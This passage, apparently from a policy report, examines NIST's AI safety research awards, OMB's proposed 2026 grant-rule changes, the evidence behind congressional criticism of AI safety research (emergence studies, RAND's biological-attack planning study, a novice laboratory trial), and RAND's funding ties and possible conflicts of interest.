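The extent of competition is harder to determine. A general notice would not have alerted other universities that NIST was ready to spend $6 million on a joint AI centre. With rolling applications, reviewers may judge a proposal against the published criteria without comparing it with similar ones. The manual allowed this method and counted it as competition. But a university that discussed the idea with NIST beforehand would have had a large advantage over one that had seen only the notice.

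Carnegie Mellon University said that its Block Center for Technology and Society had already worked closely with NIST on putting the AI Risk Management Framework into practice and on supporting red-teaming guidelines. The university also had several hundred faculty working on responsible AI, so merit could easily explain its selection. There is no evidence that NIST arranged the award in advance. To check, the committee would need to know whether NIST received other proposals for an AI centre and whether it had encouraged anyone else to submit one.

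The MITRE award is less transparent. On 22 December 2025 NIST announced that it was investing $20 million in two AI centres, one for manufacturing productivity and the other for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. It described the award as a new agreement expanding its collaboration with MITRE. MITRE (2025) also called it an expansion of a long-standing relationship, and said that it would operate both centres. NIST did not explain in its announcement how it had chosen MITRE or mention a competition.

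NIST may have used its existing FFRDC contract with MITRE, which would have let it assign the work without inviting competing proposals. MITRE already ran the FFRDC that NIST sponsors, and NIST said the partnership would draw on MITRE's long-standing mission of running such centres. But the words "award" and "agreement" could also refer to another arrangement, such as a cooperative agreement, for which Commerce's preference for competition would have applied.

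If NIST did go through the FFRDC, the infrastructure centre would fit easily within a contract for cybersecurity research. The manufacturing centre is a less obvious fit, and whether it qualifies would depend on how broadly NIST wrote the contract. The spending record should show whether the $20 million was a contract order or financial assistance. Until someone checks it, the award can't be treated as proof of favouritism or as an example of the openness that the committee leaders wanted in 2023. NIST spent more than three times as much on these centres as on Carnegie Mellon's, and told the public less about how it made the choice.

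### The 2026 proposal to change the grant rules

On 29 May 2026 OMB proposed a broad revision of 2 CFR 200. Akin's *Proposed 2 CFR Part 200 Changes* traces the proposal partly to Executive Order 14332 of August 2025, in which President Trump called for closer oversight of federal grantmaking. OMB said it aimed to improve transparency, accountability and oversight while reducing the burden on recipients, according to the law firm Wiley's *OMB Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Federal Assistance Regulations* (2026).

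The main change for research in OMB's proposed grant regulations is that senior political appointees would review every discretionary award before an agency issues it. Under the existing rules, an agency evaluates applications against written standards and an official makes the selection. The appointee's review would come after that. According to Faegre Drinker's *OMB Proposes Extensive Reformation of Federal Grant Regulations* (2026), awards would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities", and peer review would count for less. Agencies could also end a grant early because it no longer suited their priorities, much as the government can already end a contract for its own convenience.

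OMB would also gain power over the agencies. According to Holland & Knight (2026), government-wide regulations would override an agency's own where the two conflict, as far as the law permits. Commerce would therefore have less room to set its own grant procedures.

One democratic argument for review by appointees is that voters can remove them by voting out the president, but have no say over a panel of experts. Experts in a small field may also favour work that resembles their own, and the House Science Committee's leaders suspected something close to this in AI safety research. An appointee from outside the field might ask why an agency keeps funding the same few groups.

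The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy group, agrees that merit review has become slow and averse to risk but objects that political review would make matters worse. It says federal grantmaking since the Second World War has produced "a documented, challengeable record", with reviewers applying stated criteria and program officers writing down their reasons. Under the proposal, appointees could not simply defer to the reviewers' recommendations. They would have no deadline and no predictable standards to follow, and applicants whose awards they blocked could not appeal. *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say* (Vergano, 2026), published in *Scientific American*, likewise warned that the change would make the review of research grants opaque.

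FAS also drafted safeguards in case OMB keeps the review. An appointee would have 30 days to decide, after which the award would go ahead unless the agency's head extended the period in writing for good cause. The agency would have to publish its criteria before applications were due, in enough detail for applicants to judge whether they met them. If an appointee blocked or substantially changed an award, the agency would have to name the criterion the applicant failed and give the facts behind the decision. Citing the president's priorities in general terms would not be enough. FAS would not make the reviewers' advice binding, and it stressed that it did not endorse political review even with these conditions.

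FAS, in its objection, and the committee leaders, in their December letter, both feared that a few officials would decide who got research money without giving outsiders a fair chance to see or contest the reasons. The committee leaders worried that agency staff might choose partners privately, while FAS worried that political appointees might overrule a process that had been open until then.

Political review would not have solved the problem that the committee leaders described. An appointee could have approved or stopped a direct grant to RAND, but either way no other research group would have had a chance to apply. Review might even have increased the advantage of well-connected organisations, since their allies in the White House could have influenced the decision. FAS's safeguards would help applicants who lost an award in a competition, but would do little for researchers who never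 heard that money was available.

The proposal met heavy opposition. Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reported almost half a million responses and threats of litigation. Congress then passed a temporary funding law, signed on 2 September 2026. The Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026) explains that the law prevents OMB from finalising the rule, or one substantially like it, through 11 December.

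The White House also considered an executive order to add political review at the National Institutes of Health. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, objected to OMB having any say in which applicants an agency funds. She warned in a letter of 22 September that the order would undermine the institutes' merit review, and by the next day the White House was reportedly backing away from the order, according to Akin's *OMB Reaches For Congress's Purse Strings But December Is Coming*.

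OMB is still pursuing the wider proposal. The Legal 500's *Tribes* (2026) describes consultations with tribal governments that OMB scheduled for 9 and 10 November, before any final action. MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026) reports that Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said on 9 November that the administration was also midway through rewriting the FAR. If both efforts succeed, an agency in NIST's position would face new rules for both grants and contracts.

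## Scientific merit and the evidence the letter cited

An open competition helps only if reviewers can tell good research from bad. The committee leaders' second complaint was that much AI safety research was not good enough. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* quotes them telling NIST that "scientific merit and transparency must remain a paramount consideration". The letter's footnotes cited several documents, including a RAND report, and some support the complaint better than others.

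### The faults the signatories listed

The signatories wrote that findings in the field are often self-referential. They also accused organisations of making claims without evidence, producing research that others cannot reproduce, hiding behind secrecy, using tests that lack construct validity, and citing work that had not gone through robust review such as academic peer review.

A study can have one of these faults without the others. For example, researchers might give a chatbot a multiple-choice biology quiz to find out whether it helps untrained people do laboratory work.

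- Their research would be self-referential if they justified the quiz mainly by citing close colleagues, who had in turn relied on the researchers' own earlier papers.
- Their claim would lack evidence if they announced that the chatbot was dangerous and gave no results or reasoning that a reader could judge.
- Their result would not be reproducible if another team followed the same method and got a different score. This can happen to researchers who share everything, for instance because the company has since updated the chatbot.
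- They would be secretive if they withheld the questions or the scores. The result might be perfectly reproducible, but nobody outside could find out.
- The quiz would lack construct validity if it failed to measure what they said it measured. A chatbot could answer every question correctly, time after time, and still be little use to a beginner who has to handle living cells.
- Their paper would lack peer review if no independent experts had examined it before publication.

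Peer review does not guarantee that a study is free of the other faults. Reviewers rarely repeat an experiment, and those from the same small field may share the authors' assumptions. They could approve the quiz study because its statistics were correct, without asking whether quiz scores reflect laboratory skill.

Secrecy is harder to judge here than in most sciences, because a group that studies biological weapons has good reason to withhold some of what it finds. It can still publish its study design, scores and statistics. AI companies have weaker reasons for some of their secrecy, which can damage other people's research. *Brain in a Vat* (2023), a critique of claims about language models, points out that companies no longer disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether a test meant to measure reasoning is instead measuring a model's memory of answers it has already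 seen.

### "Sparks" of general intelligence

In one footnote, the signatories said that Schaeffer and colleagues had "debunked" an analysis that found "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in a language model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can handle most intellectual tasks about as well as a person.

The analysis came from Sébastien Bubeck and thirteen colleagues at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. In March 2023 they released *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a preprint of more than 150 pages about an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. They worried that the model had seen standard tests during training, so they made up many of their own. They asked it to write code to draw a unicorn, to prove in rhyming verse that there are infinitely many primes, and to explain how to stack an odd collection of objects. They also tested it on programming,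 mathematics and questions about what people in a story believed. They recorded failures, especially in arithmetic and planning, but concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early and incomplete form of AGI. They conceded that their approach was subjective and informal.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo asked in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they get bigger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) had described tasks on which models do little better than guessing until they reach a certain size, and then do much better. This worried safety researchers because a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the apparent jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers.

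A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. If the model has a chance p of getting each token right, and the tokens are independent, its chance of getting every token right in an answer of L tokens is p^L. The average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that p = exp(−(N/c)^α), where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), c is positive and α is negative, so p rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. They acknowledged that tokens are not independent, but the approximation reproduced the shape of the published jumps.

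The following invented figures show the effect for a sum with a five-digit answer:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 3.0 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 96% | 82% | 0.2 |

A researcher who counts wrong digits sees steady progress, while one who gives credit only for a perfect answer sees almost none in the first two rows and then a jump. Real results can show a similar pattern. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) cites a benchmark on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1 per cent, one with 13 billion scored 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion scored 80 per cent. The last step looks abrupt partly because it covers a thirteenfold increase in size.

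Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring. When they gave credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps turned into smooth curves. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models did better than chance. A short test can easily miss this, because a model that gets 1 per cent of questions right will score zero on a 100-question test more than a third of the time.

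The researchers then looked at BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. Of its 39 preferred scoring methods, at most five showed possible jumps, and two all-or-nothing methods accounted for more than 92 per cent of the claimed cases. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the researchers replaced one of these two methods with a score based on the probability the model gave to each answer. They also created apparent jumps in image-processing models by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

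None of this refutes Bubeck and colleagues, because their claim was about how capable one model was, while Schaeffer and colleagues' claim was about how abilities grow across a family of models. GPT-4 could have had broad abilities that developed smoothly from those of smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues also did not test GPT-4 in these experiments. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Schaeffer said of AGI that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". This leaves open whether an early form of AGI had arrived.

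"Debunked" is also too strong a word for what Schaeffer and colleagues did to the claim they actually addressed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that, on two large sets of exam questions, performance stayed flat and then improved past a certain point, even under smooth scoring. That point depended on the model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rather than directly on its size. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), rejects the claim that the jumps "evaporate" and finds that they remain in some tasks, including some in arithmetic and translation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes their suddenness as contested.

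*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the right choice of score depends on what the score means for mastery of the task, as well as on its mathematical form. Someone paying a bill needs every digit of the amount to be right, but a fall from three wrong digits to one is useful to someone trying to predict next year's models. Safety researchers often need both an all-or-nothing score and one that gives partial credit, since an attacker gains nothing from a plan that fails at the last step, but a government would like to know how many steps are left.

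The signatories could have criticised *Sparks* on better grounds. Its tests were informal, outsiders could not use the same early version of GPT-4, and it appeared without peer review, all of which are faults on the signatories' list. *Sparks* was a reasonable example, but they supported it with a paper on another subject.

That paper, by contrast, had passed peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and NeurIPS (2023) listed it among the year's award winners. Its presentation was scheduled for 14 December 2023, the date of the letter.

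### A one-sentence statement

The letter's signatories also cited a one-sentence public statement as an example of claims without evidence. The statement, published in May 2023 by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

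The statement contains no evidence and does not explain why AI might cause extinction. It is a fitting example if the signatories meant that prominent organisations talk about enormous risks without supporting what they say.

But it is a poor example of bad research because it isn't research and has no method to reproduce or measurement to validate. It shows that many people who build or study AI hold a certain opinion, which is weak evidence about the risk itself but a fair reason to investigate it. The committee's case would have been much better if the letter had cited a research paper whose conclusions went beyond its data.

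### RAND's study of biological attacks

The RAND citation is the most relevant to the dispute, because RAND was reportedly about to receive some of the money. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2023), which RAND published that October, set out a method for testing whether language models would help malicious groups plan biological attacks, and gave preliminary findings. It found that models could produce worrying text, and left the practical effect to future research.

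Worrying text from a chatbot is weak evidence of added danger, because the chatbot may only be repeating what anyone can find with a search engine. Researchers need to compare people who have a chatbot with people who have only the internet. The October report described the design of such a comparison but not its outcome. The signatories could fairly say that the report did not establish that chatbots made attacks easier, although the report made no such claim.

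RAND responded to the criticism by saying that the report had been peer reviewed. RAND's usual process differs from a journal's, in which an outside editor normally chooses the reviewers and can reject the paper. The final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), thanks three people for peer reviews. One was a RAND researcher, another was an adjunct RAND researcher who worked at a social media company, and the third was a former head of operational testing at the Defense Department. RAND managers oversaw quality assurance. This was real scrutiny by qualified people, but most of it came from people at RAND or connected to it. The report was peer reviewed, as RAND said, but the signatories could truthfully say that this was not academic peer review.

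According to the final report, terrorists used biological weapons in 36 of 209,706 recorded attacks, which it gives as 0.0001 per cent. The correct figure is about 0.017 per cent. The authors seem to have put a percentage sign on a proportion without converting it. The error doesn't affect their argument, but it shows that a simple mistake can get past several reviewers.

In January 2024, the month after the letter, RAND published the results. The study involved 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, in 15 teams of three. The main experiment used 12 of the teams and four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a chatbot labeled LLM A, and one had a different chatbot, LLM B. Each team had seven weeks to produce a written plan, and no member could spend more than 80 hours on the task.

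Eight judges, four with expertise in biology and four in security, rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They gave initial scores, met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and scored the plans again. The researchers then multiplied each plan's biological and operational ratings and took the square root. This penalises a plan with one serious weakness more than an ordinary average would. Ratings of 5 and 1, for example, give about 2.2 instead of 3.

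| Teams in the main experiment | Average score | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only (4 teams) | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and LLM A (4 teams) | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B (4 teams) | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both chatbot groups together (8 teams) | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the chatbots had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if its p-value is below 0.05, and none of these p-values was close to that. No plan reached the level defined as satisfactory on the judges' scale.

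The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Mouton and colleagues estimated that it could detect a difference of about one point, so it probably would not have detected a chatbot improving plans by half a point. They estimated that they would need ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22 points.

The teams' scores also varied widely. Three teams outside the main comparison worked on one of the scenarios with a chatbot. Two had little experience of biology or language models and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of all. But only four judges rated its plan, and they did not hold the discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. The researchers attributed the third team's success to careful reading of published science rather than to the chatbot. They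 concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

Another problem is that the study tested the chatbots only with their safeguards on. Mouton and colleagues wrote that planning an attack lay beyond the "capability frontier" of the models available in summer 2023. But LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users often went back to searching the internet. The results therefore reveal more about what those products would do for an attacker than about what the underlying models knew. The researchers said that future versions of models without safeguards might be more dangerous.

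RAND also did not study whether anyone could carry out a planned attack. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND may have overstated its results by concluding that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, when it had studied only planning. The report is more careful in places, and acknowledges that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

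Still, the study answers much of the letter's criticism. Mouton and colleagues compared the chatbots with a baseline, assigned teams at random, published the scores and admitted that they could not detect small effects. They also quoted the committee's own release and presented their work as a contribution to the metrics and test methods it had called for. One weakness is that two of the eight judges worked at RAND and two were affiliated with Gryphon, the organisations that supplied the participants. Another is that Mouton and colleagues did not report whether the judges knew which teams had used a chatbot.

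The result also bears on the charge that the field is self-referential, because a closed circle would have had reason to ignore a finding that made one of its main worries look less urgent. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* publicised the finding on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement. Its writer had shared earlier claims about the danger in the movement's newsletter and thought it important to publicise the negative result as well. One post doesn't settle how the whole community behaves, but it counts against the charge.

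### Evidence from the laboratory

Researchers then began to test whether AI could help with practical work. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes an evaluation at Los Alamos National Laboratory of how OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks. Two of the paper's five authors, Gebauer and Greg McKelvey, also worked on RAND's biological research.

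*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and much larger test, run in 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, where they worked without instruction on five tasks that modelled a process for producing viruses. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety filters that might have blocked answers.

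The design avoided several of the faults the committee leaders listed. The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began, so they could not choose a more favorable one afterwards. An independent statistician assigned participants using random numbers from a public service that NIST runs. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. However, the team released the study as a preprint, so a strict reader of the letter might still have objected that it lacked academic peer review.

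The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759).

The trial was a weaker test than the number of participants suggests, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with language models and 18.8 per cent without. They calculated that, at the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

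Other results favoured the language models. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the people with language models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Those with language models also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with language models did better on 21 of them. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

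The choice of score mattered here, much as it had for Schaeffer and colleagues. The models made no visible difference to how many people finished the work, but they gave modest and fairly consistent help when progress was measured by steps completed. The first result would reassure a regulator who asks whether chatbots let beginners complete the work, but one who wants early warning should give more weight to the second.

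Leading models had beaten experts on written biology tests, but Hong and colleagues also found that the models did not help many more beginners finish the work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. The gap between benchmarks and practice supports the signatories' concern about construct validity. That concern applies to AI companies as much as to safety groups, since companies use such benchmarks to judge how dangerous their own models are.

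Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of the group with language models would complete the core tasks, against 12 per cent of the other group. They overestimated both groups, and the large gap they expected did not appear. This is a good reason to fund experiments instead of relying on expert opinion.

The results go out of date quickly, though. The newest models tested came out in August 2025, when the trial was almost over, and Hong and colleagues warned against using the results to estimate the worst that leading systems could do. Some of the participants' difficulties came from the models, which often gave wrong answers on the task that needed the most technical analysis. Newer models may make fewer mistakes. Other difficulties came from participants' inexperience with laboratory work and with asking chatbots the right questions. Better answers alone might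 help less with those, but easier interfaces and automated laboratories could reduce the need for either skill. The trial is a useful baseline, but it can't show that the models of late 2026 are equally unhelpful.

### Whether AI safety research is measurement science

One of Politico's anonymous sources made the broader charge that the existential-risk community, a network of researchers and funders who worry about threats to humanity's survival, "does not meet measurement science". The source seems to have meant that NIST, as a measurement agency, should not be paying them.

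Another laboratory can repeat NIST's traditional measurements and get the same answer within a stated margin of error. RAND's 2024 study did not meet this standard. Its scores depended on the opinions of eight people, and differences between teams outweighed any effect of the chatbots. The researchers valued repeatable methods, but argued that too much standardisation of such tests produces "brittle solutions", because real attackers don't follow a script. That is a sensible view of security planning, but it fits awkwardly with an agency whose work depends on standard methods.

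However, the same objection applies to most research on language models in 2023. Computer scientists could not agree on whether models' abilities appeared suddenly, because the answer depended on how those abilities were scored. NIST had said that the field needed a new measurement science. If the agency had funded only groups with validated measures, it would have found few to fund, whichever harms they studied.

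Supporters of early funding reply that developing validated measures costs money, because someone must try out a test, find out why it gives inconsistent results, improve it and have others repeat it. RAND's main experiment took up to 2,880 hours of participants' time, so one ten times as large could take nearly 29,000. Cheaper methods need checking too. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe a RAND system that uses software to grade models' answers about laboratory procedures. They say they need to study its accuracy more rigorously before drawing firm conclusions about how well it works.

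Several groups wanted the government to support this kind of development. Anthropic, an AI developer, argued in *An AI policy tool for today* that more money would let NIST build on basic measurement techniques, standardise them and provide shared places to test AI systems. Anthropic has a stake in this, since official tests would affect its own products and those of its competitors. In the month of the letter, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the president, called for American leadership in measuring AI systems and their effects on people, including marginalised communities, in *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023). Data & Society also wanted NIST to build agreement on better methods.

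Commentators agreed less about how far NIST should go. A commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that proposals to have NIST evaluate AI systems itself could draw it into politics. CNAS (2024) credited NIST's success to its neutrality and its focus on measurement science, and called the AI Safety Institute increasingly politicised. By contrast, *On the US AI Safety Institute* argues that measuring catastrophic risks is obviously a job for government, though its author thinks the AI safety community concentrates too heavily on particular kinds of risk.

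The case for early funding is strong, but it only supports paying people to develop and check new tests, including people whose first attempts were flawed. It does not justify treating their early results as settled or writing them into guidance that companies may have to follow. It also gives no reason to favour RAND over another group that could do the same work.

NIST could have addressed much of the complaint about research quality through the terms of its awards. It could have required recipients to register their main outcomes in advance, keep judges from knowing which participants had used AI, and publish everything that was safe to publish. It could also have funded a second team to repeat the most important experiments. In an open competition, the notice would have set out these conditions, and reviewers could have rejected any applicant, including RAND, whose plan did not meet them.

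## Funder ties and conflicts of interest at RAND

The six signatories did not mention RAND's funders in the December letter. That concern appeared in Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, which cited the two anonymous sources who named RAND. Both said that lawmakers and staff on the House Science Committee were worried about RAND's affiliation with Open Philanthropy and its growing focus on existential risks from AI. No committee member said so on the record. One of the sources worked on AI policy for a major technology company, and federal AI tests could affect that company's business. This is a reason for caution about the source, but readers can check many of the underlying facts.

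### Open Philanthropy's gifts

In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million for work on emerging technology, in two gifts that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend at his discretion. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists the April gift in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, and Open Philanthropy lists the October gift in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Later gifts include one in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* and another in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

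| Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | A technology policy training programme and a research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | A training programme, a research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China |
| 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | Emerging technology fellowships and research |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
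| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four purposes as in October 2023 |

The research fund was meant to inform policymakers about technology and security. Open Philanthropy did not list work for NIST or on the executive order among the uses of either 2023 gift.

RAND's revenue in the year to September 2023 was $467.2 million, according to Cause IQ, which compiles nonprofits' tax returns. The two gifts together equal 3.4 per cent of that, but the October gift arrived in the next financial year. The April gift alone made up about 1.2 per cent. RAND also spent federal money that year, recorded in ProcurementExpress' *Audit 310071* (2024), equal to 64 per cent of its revenue. In the previous year, federal agencies supplied about $273 million of RAND's $356 million, according to InfluenceWatch.

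The 2023 total may be higher than $16 million. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, which draws on tax filings, also lists two Good Ventures grants under 2023, of $10 million and $666,667, that do not match any announced gift. If RAND received all four grants that year, Good Ventures gave it nearly $27 million, still less than 6 per cent of its revenue.

These small percentages can mislead, though. Good Ventures accounts for $39.3 million (79 per cent) of the $50.0 million in grants to RAND that Grantable found for 2020 to 2024. RAND says it uses philanthropy to tackle questions that may be too big, complex or new for its clients, and AI policy was such a question in 2023. A donor that supplied a few per cent of RAND's income could therefore have supplied much of the money for its work on AI. The donor's share of that AI funding would be the best measure of RAND's dependence, but total revenue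 figures do not show it.

### RAND's part in the executive order

Matheny and Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. Matheny held several senior posts there between March 2021 and June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He had earlier founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which also received money from Open Philanthropy. Alstott directed RAND's centre for technology and security policy. Politico described both men as effective altruists.

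Some of RAND's ideas for AI policy were public four months before Biden signed the order. In June 2023, Matheny told the House Science Committee that companies should have to report very large training runs, such as those using more than 10^26 operations. (An operation is one arithmetic step, and the total is a rough measure of the computation used to train a model.) He also recommended safety evaluations and red-team tests for large models before release, and enough resources for NIST to continue its work on AI risk (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). The order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models.

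Politico reported on 15 December 2023 that RAND, besides testifying, had given the White House written drafts. Among the sources used here, the fullest account of that report comes from one of RAND's opponents, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. His letter to Matheny, released by the committee (2024), cited Politico's finding that Alstott and other RAND staff had provided "substantial" drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4, which contains both the reporting requirements for developers and most of NIST's tasks. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) connects RAND with the reporting requirements.

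RAND gave a narrower account. According to Cruz's summary, its spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. Cruz wrote that Matheny had openly acknowledged RAND's help with the drafting days before Biden signed it. These statements could all be true if Alstott and others did the work and Matheny only knew about it.

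Cruz also argued that the order adopted all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. The overlap suggests that RAND was influential, but it doesn't show who wrote the provisions, since White House officials could have taken ideas from public testimony or from others with similar views. Cruz's letter should also be read with caution, because he presented the order as a plan to control speech and called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, although its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

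People disagreed about whether any of this was improper. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, Schreckinger (2023) interviewed Brendan Bordelon, the Politico reporter who broke the story. Bordelon had obtained a recording of an internal meeting where RAND employees voiced concern about the think tank's AI work. He did not think it unusual for officials to move from the White House to a think tank that advises it, but he was more troubled by their links to an ideological movement with ties to leading AI companies. According to Liberty Nation, an AI researcher went further, telling Politico that RAND had become an "influence operation" by making the initial recommendations instead of helping the administration with its own priorities. But governments regularly ask think tanks for ideas, and RAND's president had offered several of his at a public hearing.

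### Ties to Anthropic

In September 2023 Anthropic, a leading AI company, named Matheny as one of the first five trustees of a trust that can elect and remove some of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as "financially disinterested" and says they would elect a majority of the board within four years. Matheny was a trustee when Biden signed the order and when NIST staff described the planned awards three days later.

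He left the trust in December 2023. Anthropic said he did so to pre-empt potential conflicts with RAND's policy work, in a notice that Stein-Perlman quotes in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). The notice doesn't include the exact date, so it is unclear whether he resigned before or after the committee leaders sent their letter. Cruz still described him as a trustee in September 2024.

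Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the October 2023 gift to RAND, sat on Anthropic's board until May 2024, when Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* announced his departure. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. The Washington Examiner reports that he transferred his stake, by then worth roughly $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Cruz's letter also mentions a link to OpenAI through Tasha McCauley, an adjunct at RAND who served on that company's board until November 2023.

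A donor who owned part of Anthropic had funded RAND on the advice of an Anthropic director, and RAND's president could help choose Anthropic's board. There is no evidence that Anthropic directed RAND's work. But if NIST had asked RAND to test Anthropic's models that autumn, NIST would have needed to know about all three links.

### Four kinds of tie and the federal rules

The word "conflict" can refer to several situations that call for different remedies:

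- Someone with a financial stake gains or loses money depending on the result, like a tester who owns shares in the company whose product she tests. She can sell the shares or leave the project.
- An organisational conflict of interest arises when an organisation's other work or interests could bias what it does for the government or give it an unfair advantage. The organisation may be able to separate the two jobs, or the agency may have to choose someone else.
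- An organisation that depends on a funder needs that funder's future support, and may avoid subjects or findings that would put it at risk. More varied funding helps.
- People with a shared outlook have similar beliefs about what matters, whether or not money connects them. An agency can balance one outlook by involving people with another.

Federal contracting rules deal mainly with organisational conflicts. As the Federal Acquisition Regulation stood in 2023, it covered nonprofits as well as companies, and contracting officers had to identify significant conflicts early and avoid, neutralise or mitigate them before making an award. The Government Accountability Office and the courts recognise three types:

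- Biased ground rules arise when an organisation, while working for the government, helps to set the terms of a later contract that it could win. It might write the requirements to suit itself.
- Impaired objectivity arises when an organisation would have to judge its own work, or something else in which it has an interest.
- Unequal access to information arises when an organisation learns something useful and nonpublic through government work, and its competitors don't have it.

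The courts require hard facts and do not accept suspicion alone.

Grants follow a different rule, 2 CFR 200.112, which requires each agency to have a conflict-of-interest policy and recipients to disclose potential conflicts to the agency in writing as that policy requires. The section does not list the three types of conflict, and a disclosed conflict does not automatically rule out an award. The committee and Politico both described the planned awards as grants, so RAND would probably have had to follow this disclosure rule rather than the stricter contracting rules. It is still useful to ask whether a grant involves any of the three types.

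### Whether RAND shaped rules for its own benefit

Biased ground rules are the most serious possibility, because RAND reportedly helped write an order and then stood to receive money for helping carry it out. In a similar case, the contracting regulation generally bars an organisation from supplying services if it helped write the work statement for the competition or provided material leading "directly, predictably, and without delay" to one.

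The timing looks bad for RAND, since NIST staff described the planned awards only three days after Biden signed the order. The other two parts of the test are harder to meet. The order left NIST to decide whether to pay for outside research, what to study and whom to choose. When RAND's staff advised the White House, they could have expected the order to increase demand for AI research in general, but it is much less clear that they could have predicted a NIST award to RAND.

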